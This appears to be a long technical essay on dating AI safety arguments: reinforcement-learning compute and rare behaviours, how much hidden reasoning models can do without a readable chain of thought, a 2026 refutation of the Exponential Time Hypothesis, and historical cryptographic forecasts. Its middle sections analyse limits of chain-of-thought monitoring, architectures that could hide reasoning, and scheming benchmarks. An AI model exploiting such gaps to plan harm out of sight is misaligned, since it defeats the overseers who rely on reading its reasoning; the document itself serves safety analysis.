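When developers first began training reasoning models, they increased reinforcement learning compute much faster than total training compute. OpenAI announced o3 in April 2025, seven months after releasing its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and reported using ten times as much training compute for reinforcement learning as before. A tenfold rise every seven months is 1.7 OOM a year, which would use up a 3 OOM margin in 21 months. In July 2025, xAI said the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 was at the scale of pretraining, the main stage of training on text.

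That pace can't last, because reinforcement learning is part of total training compute. If it already takes half, its share can only double, a one-time gain of 0.3 OOM. After that it can grow no faster than the total. A developer that still uses only 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning could add 2 OOM within a single model generation, so an outsider who assumes fivefold growth a year could be wrong by almost three years.

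Estimating the chance that a rare behaviour appears also requires converting compute into attempts. For each token, a model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight to generate it and the usual 6 to train on it. With 10¹¹ active weights and 10,000 tokens per attempt, each attempt takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was used for such attempts, the run had about 3 × 10¹⁰ of them, and a behaviour with p = 10⁻¹² per attempt had about a 3% chance of appearing.

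The number of attempts may grow more slowly than compute, because models are getting larger and writing longer answers. In Zhang's experiments, reinforcement learning doubled the average response length from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. Doubling the length halves the number of attempts that can be run with the same compute, which makes the safety argument last five months longer. But a longer attempt also gives the model more opportunities to show the behaviour, so p may rise too.

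## Reasoning that models do without writing it down

Besides the limits on what training can put into a model, discussed so far, a related argument limits how much a trained model can work out without leaving a written record. A language model produces text one token at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through its layers once, in a fixed order. This run is called a forward pass. A long calculation doesn't fit into one pass, so the model writes out intermediate results before its answer and reads them back in later passes. This written reasoning is called its chain of thought.

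If a harmful plan takes more reasoning than a model can do internally, part of the plan has to appear in the chain of thought, where a person or a monitoring program can read it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) formalize this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

The argument relies on two limits that weaken at different speeds. The architecture limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence in one forward pass, and this changes only when developers change the architecture. Within that limit, a model can do only what it has learned in training, and what it learns can improve with every generation.

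### The limit set by the architecture

A forward pass involves an enormous number of operations, but most run in parallel. The argument depends on the longest chain of operations where each needs the previous one's result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this chain by treating the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Multiplying two numbers takes one step. Adding n numbers takes about log₂(n) steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The depth of a network is the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Its opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one piece of readable text and the next.

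Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, the limit is

11,322 + 20 × log₂(T)

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662 steps, and halving the length would save only 20. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole calculation can be up to 11.7 million steps long, but a reader sees a new token at least every 11,662 steps.

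This limit rises slowly as models grow. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many weights as Gemma 3 1B but is only 2.6 times as deep. If depth in frontier models followed the same pattern, and their number of weights grew as the square root of training compute that rises fivefold a year, their depth would grow by about 26% a year. A different design can reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3.

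The depth limit alone isn't enough to predict when the safety argument will stop holding, because nobody knows how many steps a harmful plan takes. Complexity theory suggests that some planning takes many steps. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, including planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. But that result applies to planning problems in general as their size grows without limit. A particular harmful plan may be short, or the model may have read it in training and only need to recall it.

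### What models have learned to do within the limit

Researchers test the second support by making a model answer without writing any reasoning first. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts this way. In his test question, the model had to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168).

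A 2024 experiment by Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans supported the prediction. They trained models on made-up facts and put the two facts needed for each question in separate documents. The models learned the individual facts, but when they didn't write out their reasoning, they answered the questions no better than chance.

Gao had set a deadline of 2026 for his question. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported that by then Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 trials. Two older Claude models also got it right every time if the prompt included ten worked examples or repeated the question five times. This is weak evidence of a general ability, because it is only one question and had been public for almost three years. But in wider tests, Redwood found that recent models could also answer some other two- and three-step questions.

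In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. He estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes.

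The next large change came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

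*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post by another research team, used a broader set of 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
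| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Turning these scores into a single horizon was difficult because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks alone gave 2.5 hours, with practically no upper limit on the uncertainty. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The team thinks the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

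One reader reasonably objected that the imaginary failures were unjustified, since Astra might well solve some two-hour problems. The reader would conclude only that the horizon, if the model has one at all, is probably above 8 minutes. On the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable estimate, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of a model's actions, with a median of about 2 to 3 minutes.

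Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's competition mathematics score by about 12 points. Extra tokens barely lengthen the chain of sequential steps, but they let the model do more work in parallel, so a test without them can underestimate what the model can do.

### Reading a date from the trend

The calculation is like the one for training budgets, with minutes of human reasoning in place of FLOP. Let h be the current horizon, d the time it takes to double, and H the amount of reasoning that the harmful plan requires. The horizon reaches H after

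T = d × log₂(H/h)

This is the earlier formula T = m/s with m = log₁₀(H/h). A doubling every nine months makes s about 0.40 OOM a year.

Greenblatt's trend starts at 3.5 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every nine months, which would have put the horizon at 30.9 minutes in April 2028. By AISI's measurement, Astra reached that level 19 months early. *Think Fast*, an earlier paper by the same team as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used data from 2019 to April 2026 and gave median forecasts of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the lowest figure in the later paper's range for Astra, 8 minutes, is above the median forecast for 2028.

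A forecast made today has to decide what the jump means. It could be a one-time gain, after which the old trend continues from a higher level, or it could be the start of faster growth. The table assumes, for illustration, that a harmful plan needs eight hours of human reasoning:

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches eight hours | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes, November 2025 | 9 months | spring 2031 | The forecast before Astra |
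| 30.9 minutes, September 2026 | 17 months | spring 2032 | One-time jump, then a slow reading of the *Think Fast* forecast |
| 8 minutes, September 2026 | 9 months | early 2031 | Lowest estimate for Astra |
| 30.9 minutes, September 2026 | 9 months | late summer 2029 | One-time jump, then Greenblatt's trend |
| 60 minutes, September 2026 | 9 months | end of 2028 | Highest estimate for Astra |
| 30.9 minutes, September 2026 | 3 months | late summer 2027 | Growth continues at the pace from Opus 4.5 to Astra |

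The last row extrapolates from only two points, measured by different people, so it is a stress test, but nobody can rule it out until the next few models have been tested. The dates span almost five years, and the doubling time affects them more than the uncertainty about Astra's current horizon does. An error in the eight-hour assumption matters less. If the plan needs 16 hours, the date is only nine months later with a nine-month doubling time.

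All these dates use the horizon at which a model succeeds half the time, which is too lenient for a safety case. A plan that works one time in ten may still be unacceptable. The curve that the team fitted with its imaginary benchmarks gives Astra's chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/18.7)^0.554)

For an eight-hour problem this is 14%. A developer who can accept at most a 10% chance would therefore have no margin today, even though the table gives dates between 2027 and 2032. A safety case that uses such a trend should state the highest acceptable success rate before it gives a date. The curve's value for long problems is also little more than a guess, because a single curve evidently describes this model badly. It gives 26% for two-hour problems, although the team had assumed that Astra would fail them all.

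### What could break the trend

Changes to the architecture could remove the first support. In a design with a continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its internal numbers straight back into its first layer instead of turning them into a word. Each hidden thought adds another full pass to the chain. With 1,000 of them, a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B could carry out 11.7 million steps in a row, the same number as before, without producing any readable tokens along the way. Ordinary growth in depth, at 26% a year, would take about 30 years to produce the same thousandfold increase.

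Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out the limit for other designs. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a transformer's depth grows only with the logarithm of that length. If a model can read from and write to a memory that people can't interpret, and the memory persists between conversations, architecture and text length no longer set any limit.

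A less drastic change is to run the same layers several times for each token. Looping a block of layers four times makes that block at most four times as deep if each loop uses only results computed for earlier tokens in the same loop or a previous one. If an early loop can use the results of a later loop on a previous token, the hidden chain can grow with the length of the text.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt commented that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI has not attributed the improvement in unwritten reasoning to architecture alone. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning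 without a chain of thought improves with some architectural changes, and also as the base model gets better at predicting text. Almost every new generation of models predicts text better, whatever its design. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

Outsiders need to know which of the two causes was responsible, because an architecture change happens once while prediction keeps improving. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure for this purpose. Such reports would show when the architectural limit had changed, but it would still be necessary to test models without written reasoning to see how much hidden reasoning they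 could do within that limit.

Training methods could also change the trend even if depth stays the same. The parity experiments that gradually removed written steps are a small example, since the same network learned to do internally what it had previously needed to write out.

### Puzzles and harmful plans

One objection to all these measurements is that they use mathematics problems and puzzles rather than harmful plans. Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for a model. A person may spend half an hour on a competition problem because the right idea is hard to find, whereas a model may recognise the type of problem at once. Real planning requires taking account of a particular situation, predicting how people will react and adapting when something goes wrong. Astra failed on most Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which suggests that it still has trouble when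 many constraints interact, even in puzzles that take a person only a few minutes.

The objection makes any specific date less certain, but it doesn't restore the margin, because the error could go either way. Astra also improved on the benchmarks' strategy questions, which are closer to the behaviour that worries people. Without written reasoning, it scored 92% on the numerical-answer version of a set called "strategic scheming", compared with 68% for GPT-5.5. On the open-ended version, it scored 85%, compared with 36%. These are test questions with known answers, though, and the open-ended set has only 97 of them.

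Readers of the Astra post disagreed about how much reasoning a harmful plan would take. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to decide to do something harmful and think of a first step, and that a model could repeat this many times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is not enough for real long-term planning or ambitious research if the AI companies are reasonably competent.

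The depth limit helps settle part of this disagreement. In an ordinary transformer, many short stretches of hidden reasoning don't add up to one long one unless the model writes something down in between, because only written tokens carry results from the last layers back to the first. A long plan must therefore leave traces in the text, although a depth calculation assumes, rather than shows, that people can understand those traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, and suggests that the remaining risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A safety case for Astra could therefore still use the argument for plans that clearly need days of thought, but not for a harmful act that a person could think through in a few minutes.

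## The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026

Several of the bounds discussed so far assume, without proof, that some other problem is hard. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the most widely used such assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The refutation removed the support for hundreds of theorems but did not reduce any safety margin measured in FLOP.

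### The hypothesis and the two proofs

ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause has at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods take 2^(cn) steps for some c below 1, and researchers had lowered c repeatedly. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this progress has a limit, and that for some c above zero no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps.

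The evidence for the hypothesis was indirect. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) explained in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* that an algorithm that refuted it would also give faster algorithms for a family of other problems, which seemed unlikely.

OpenAI published such an algorithm on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own a few hours later. Both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The running time is

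2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c above zero. The algorithms also work for clauses of any fixed length, which refutes a stronger version called SETH. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer verifies step by step, the day after its model found it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker running time that still refutes ETH. Anthropic also checked its own proof in Lean, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

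According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), Anthropic's method turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair shares some bits. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each extra level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by about √2, so dividing the exponent by 16 takes eight levels and raises K to the 256th power. This relationship produces the √log n in the running time and explains why the savings arrive so slowly.

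Paturi and Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis, reacted differently in an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Paturi was surprised but said that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, felt vindicated. The three are organising an independent review and told OpenAI that nobody should take their involvement as certification.

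### How a conditional bound works

A conditional bound rests on a reduction, which translates one problem into another. Suppose a reduction quickly turns any 3-SAT formula of size s (variables plus clauses) into an instance of another problem with size N = s^b. A fast algorithm for the other problem would then also solve 3-SAT quickly, so if 3-SAT is hard, the other problem is hard too.

When 3-SAT turns out to be easier than expected, a translation from 3-SAT to another problem is still correct, but it proves less about how hard that problem is. The other problem may still be as hard as people thought.

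Many of the lower bounds that relied on ETH become only slightly weaker under a replacement hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. Under SH, the reduction above rules out algorithms for the other problem that take 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps. For example, finding a route that visits every point of a planar network once has b = 2, so SH rules out exponents of N^(0.5−ε), whereas ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √N.

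Replacing ETH with SH loses finer distinctions, such as the one between a cost of 2^k and a cost of 2^(k log k). Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails.

The refutation makes another problem easier only if that problem translates into 3-SAT without growing much. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation needs too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the speedup.

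Fitting a neural network to data presents a similar problem. For a network with 1,000 one-bit weights, trying every setting of the weights takes 2^1,000 attempts. The obvious translation into 3-SAT also needs variables for the network's intermediate results on each training example. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 of these variables per example, the formula has about 10 million variables. The new algorithm would have to divide the exponent by 10,000 just to match a search through the weights.

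### Which learning results lost their support

Some theorems about training small networks assumed ETH. For two-layer networks of ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative, known brute-force methods find the best weights in time that grows as a power of the number of examples, and the exponent rises with the number of input dimensions. In 2022, Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier proved that no method can do essentially better if ETH holds.

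Surbhi Goel, Adam Klivans and colleagues proved in 2021 that training such networks to a given accuracy takes a long time. Some of their bounds assume Gap-ETH, a version of ETH about formulas that are either satisfiable or far from it. Gap-ETH implies ETH, so Gap-ETH is false too. They also proved that finding the best weights for even a single ReLU is NP-hard. The refutation doesn't affect that result, which needs only P ≠ NP, the much weaker assumption that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.

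A third group concerns decision trees and DNF formulas, which combine simple conditions with "and" and "or". *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) reports that Koch, Strassle and Tan proved that no algorithm that must output a DNF formula can learn these from arbitrary examples in roughly n^(log log s) time, where s is the size of the tree or formula. They assumed the randomised version of ETH, which covers algorithms that make random choices. It also covers algorithms that make none, so OpenAI's algorithm refutes this version as well.

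Learning theorists have begun to look for replacements for the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues describe Xiaoyu Li's proposal to assume that solving formulas of total length L takes more than 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps. The new algorithms already refute this assumption for c below ½, and larger values remain open.

| Learning result | What it assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force is nearly optimal for two-layer ReLU networks | ETH | Lost its support |
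| Some time bounds for training ReLU networks to a given accuracy | Gap-ETH | Lost their support |
| Decision trees and DNF formulas are slow to learn | Randomised ETH | Lost its support |
| Finding the best single ReLU is NP-hard | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Two-layer networks are hard to learn | Learning with Rounding is hard | Unaffected |
| SGD on symmetric starting weights fails on a fixed function | A cryptographic problem is hard | Unaffected |
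| SQ bounds for hidden parities and hidden directions | Nothing, but only SQ methods count | Unaffected |

The results that lost their support were already poorly suited to safety arguments, because they show only that some training sets are hard, and those may be sets built specially to encode a 3-SAT formula.

Cryptographic assumptions come closer, because they concern secrets drawn at random. For such secrets, some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Most cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton showed in 1993, as Nanashima explains in a talk on learning, that if no one-way functions exist, an efficient learner succeeds on average whenever a computer can efficiently generate both the secret function and the examples. A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn such a secret would therefore also prove that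 one-way functions exist, and so that P ≠ NP.

The remaining option is to use unconditional bounds, which rely on no unproven assumptions but cover fewer methods, as the SQ bounds do. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the October refutations make unconditional bounds more important, though it covers only circuits of constant depth.

### Why no practical margin moved

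ETH never supplied a value of L. Like other asymptotic bounds, it leaves out the constants, including the size of c, and so does SH. Anyone who put a date on an ETH-based argument must have taken L from somewhere else, usually from the speed of the best known algorithm.

The new algorithms don't improve on that speed at any size a computer could handle. Interia, citing a published analysis it doesn't name, reports that the new approach beats exhaustive search only with at least 10 million variables. The detailed analyses give vastly larger numbers. According to Majdoddin, Anthropic's paper says that its bound in the number of clauses beats exhaustive search only when the logarithm of that number exceeds 8,000, which means at least 2^8,000 clauses. Majdoddin also cites Stefan Szeider's calculation that OpenAI's main algorithm is just exhaustive search below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

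A figure in the millions could come from ignoring the constant hidden in the big-O notation. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would drop below n once n passed 65,536.

Majdoddin then tried to bring the crossover point down, comparing the new method with the best older algorithms instead of naive search:

| Type of formula | Original crossover | Improved crossover |
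|---|---|---|
| As many clauses as variables, counting solutions | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^420 clauses |
| Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

The smallest of these, 2^420, is about 10¹²⁶. Reading a formula of that length takes at least that many operations, and compute budgets growing fivefold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not reach that number until about 2170. Better engineering of the same design won't close the gap, because Majdoddin proves that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can gain an advantage below about 2^6,000 variables. A different design might, but nobody has one. Fortnow expects that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs people use to solve SAT problems in practice.

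### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other standard assumptions had been refuted earlier the same month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the usual method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Many researchers believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model.

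For a list of a trillion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the running time by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.0008), or about 2%, if the constant factors are equal. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases by that much in five days. The list would need 10^1,250 numbers for the running time to fall by a factor of ten. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the saving is 0.7%.

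William Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, suggests replacing the old conjectures with weaker ones, such as a minimum exponent of 1.5 for 3SUM and 2.5 for shortest paths, and jokes that they'll last until AI finds an algorithm with exponent 1.499999. A safety argument that needed the 3SUM exponent to be exactly 2 would have failed in October, but one that needed 3SUM on a trillion numbers to take 10²⁴ steps would have been barely affected.

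By contrast, reusing training data refuted no hardness assumption, but it could reduce the compute needed to find a hidden direction by 8 orders of magnitude. A safety case therefore needs to track separately whether an assumption is true and how much compute a task takes.

### Between a claim and its verdict

Claims to have broken an assumption can also be wrong. In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed to have a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which involve finding particular points in regular grids with hundreds of dimensions. Other researchers refuted the claim in August. The presumed hardness of lattice problems underlies much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. It also supports the assumption that Learning with Rounding is hard, which the bound for two-layer networks relies on.

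The claim would have mattered little, though, to a safety argument about training on ordinary chips, even if it had been right. Those chips can't run a quantum algorithm, so the argument needs Learning with Rounding to be hard only for ordinary computers. The first step after any such announcement is therefore to recalculate the margin as if the claim were true. Refuting ETH doesn't change the margin, so the developer can keep using the argument while rewriting its justification.

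If the claimed algorithm would remove the margin, the developer must estimate how likely it is to be correct. Suppose the safety case accepts at most a 1% chance that the model has the behaviour. A developer who thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being right can't keep relying on the argument alone, unless other evidence makes the behaviour unlikely. Relying on it until experts agree would mean accepting more risk than the safety case allows. The developer can suspend the argument for new decisions, use other safeguards in the meantime, and restore the argument if the claim fails.

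How long it takes to confirm a result depends on the kind of proof. An ordinary algorithm can be tested on small cases, but a quantum algorithm may need a machine that doesn't exist, and the ETH algorithms do nothing useful on any input that fits in a computer. A Lean proof avoids this problem because people need to check only that the formal statement is the intended one. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume ETH was finished.

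Both companies' models had produced their proofs ten days before the public knew. This delay did no harm, but an algorithm that worked at practical sizes would have made some safety cases wrong for ten days without their owners knowing. Aaronson has heard from his sources that AI companies are now discreetly testing whether their internal models can break important cryptographic systems, so there may be more unpublished results.

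### Whether AI makes assumptions fall faster

ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths all failed within a month, though none had been refuted before October 2026. ETH had stood for 27 years, and Aaronson describes the other two conjectures as half a century old, for a combined total of about 127 years without a refutation. Applied to those years, the 3/n rule would have given each assumption at most a 2.4% chance of failing per year.

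The rule failed because it treats every year as an equal test. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) uses ETH and 3SUM to show how little the usual evidence for hardness can guarantee. That evidence consists largely of reductions and of people's failure to find better algorithms, and such failure is much weaker evidence about what a new kind of searcher will find. Two companies' models refuted ETH on the same day, which suggests that the problem had come within reach of the best models and that a slower company would have found the proof soon afterwards.

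AI also works on many problems at once. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried a model on about 4,000 open problems and that it solved about 10% of them, using roughly three hours of computation per solved problem. Several assumptions can therefore fail around the same time, so a safety case that rests on two of them is less protected than it would be if they failed independently.

The three refuted assumptions may make hardness assumptions in general look weaker than they are. They attract attention because they fell, while P ≠ NP and the main cryptographic assumptions still stand. AI can also strengthen an assumption. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many researchers had assumed in their work on how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Gasarch counts one of his four favourite hardness assumptions as proved and three as refuted.

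The October refutations also changed only how the required compute grows in the limit. Results that threaten actual systems are a better guide for safety margins. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes two that Anthropic published in July, an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Two results are too few to estimate a rate.

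A developer still has to choose an annual failure rate for the assumption. At 2.4% a year, the assumption has an 81% chance of lasting through a shelf life of 8.6 years. At 10%, the chance is 40%. The higher rate is a guess, but after October it is easier to defend than the lower one for a precise conjecture about an exponent. The October results give little reason to change the rate for a claim that a particular instance takes at least 10³² FLOP to solve, since none of them noticeably reduced the compute needed for any instance of practical size.

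## How cryptographers date their hardness claims

The October refutations didn't help anyone read an encrypted message, because cryptography depends on how much computation an attack takes at the sizes people use. An encryption key is safe only while breaking it takes more computation than an attacker can do. Computers get faster and attacks improve, so cryptographers have been putting dates on their hardness claims for almost fifty years. Some of those dates have passed, so we can check the forecasts.

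The best-known forecasts concern RSA, an encryption and signature system invented in 1977. An RSA key contains a public number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N (find the primes) can read messages sent to the key's owner and forge the owner's signature. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the difficulty of the problems behind many other public-key schemes is also an open question. L is therefore the amount of computation the best known attack needs.

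### RSA-129

In August 1977 the columnist Martin Gardner published a message in *Scientific American* encrypted with a 129-digit RSA modulus, and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. The column included an estimate by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers of the day.

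Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored RSA-129 in April 1994. About 600 volunteers lent them some 1,600 machines for eight months. The computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second.

The drop from 40 quadrillion years to eight months is 16.8 OOM. If the 1977 estimate was for a machine running a million instructions a second, the volunteers' machines together ran about 7,500 times as fast, which explains 3.9 OOM. The other 12.9 OOM came from needing fewer instructions.

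Very little of that was progress in algorithms. In February 1978, RSA's inventors published a formula for the best factoring method they knew:

steps ≈ exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

For RSA-129, this gives 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would take about 19,000 years at a million steps a second. The magazine's estimate was two trillion times as long.

| Source of the error | Factor | OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 estimate far above the 1978 formula | 2 × 10¹² | 12.3 |
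| Better algorithms by 1994 | 4 | 0.6 |
| More and faster computers | 7,500 | 3.9 |
| Total | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 16.8 |

The figure for algorithms is probably too low, because each step in the formula handles long numbers and takes many instructions. Even so, most of the error was already in the original estimate. Someone starting from the 1978 formula would have needed to assume a combined growth rate of only 0.27 OOM a year to get the date right.

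### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's computer science laboratory. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit number, and repeats this about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work.

Rivest assumed 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. He expected chips to become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034, the year he expected a solver who bought the fastest computer every year to finish. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop computer. He averaged about 720,000 squarings a second, whereas Rivest had forecast about 53,000 for 2016.

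Rivest's hardware forecast overestimated clock speed and underestimated the work done per clock cycle. He expected 10 GHz by 2012, but Fabrot's processor ran at no more than about 4 GHz, so on clock speed alone the puzzle should have taken longer to solve than planned. But each cycle did about 45 times as much useful work as the forecast implied. A factor of about four came from moving from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, which cuts the multiplications needed for a squaring to a quarter. The remaining factor of 11 or so came from better software and other processor improvements, which are hard to separate. A second team, using a programmable chip and a faster squaring method, was on course to finish in about two months.

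For a learning-hardness argument, the risk is therefore in the starting measurement. If a team measures L with inefficient code, an engineer can shorten the argument's shelf life by improving the code, without any new theory. Growth in spending would have mattered much less to LCS35 than to a training bound, because most of that money buys more parallel chips and the puzzle's squarings must be done in sequence. The puzzle could also have failed if someone had factored its 2,048-bit number, which would have let them skip nearly all the squarings.

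### Lenstra and Verheul's schedule

Arjen Lenstra, who had worked on RSA-129, and Eric Verheul published a general method for choosing key lengths in 2001. They began with a cipher called DES, which they considered adequate for commercial use until 1982. Breaking it took about 500,000 MIPS-years. They then assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months and attackers' budgets double every ten years. An attack in year y is out of reach if it takes at least

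W(y) = 5 × 10⁵ × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) MIPS-years

Factoring has a separate rate for algorithms, which halves the cost every 18 months from 1999. In that year a 512-bit RSA key took about 10⁴ MIPS-years to factor. For longer keys, the cost of the best known method, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The calculation for 2026 goes like this:

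1. In the 44 years since 1982, computing power per dollar grows by 2^29.3 and budgets by 2^4.4, so W is 7.1 × 10¹⁵ MIPS-years.
2. In the 27 years since 1999, better algorithms cut the cost by 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. The key must therefore cost 1.9 × 10²¹ MIPS-years to factor by 1999 methods.
3. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁷ times the cost of a 512-bit key.
4. The growth formula reaches this ratio at 2,236 bits.

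By the same calculation, 1,024-bit keys were adequate until 2001 and 2,048-bit keys until 2022.

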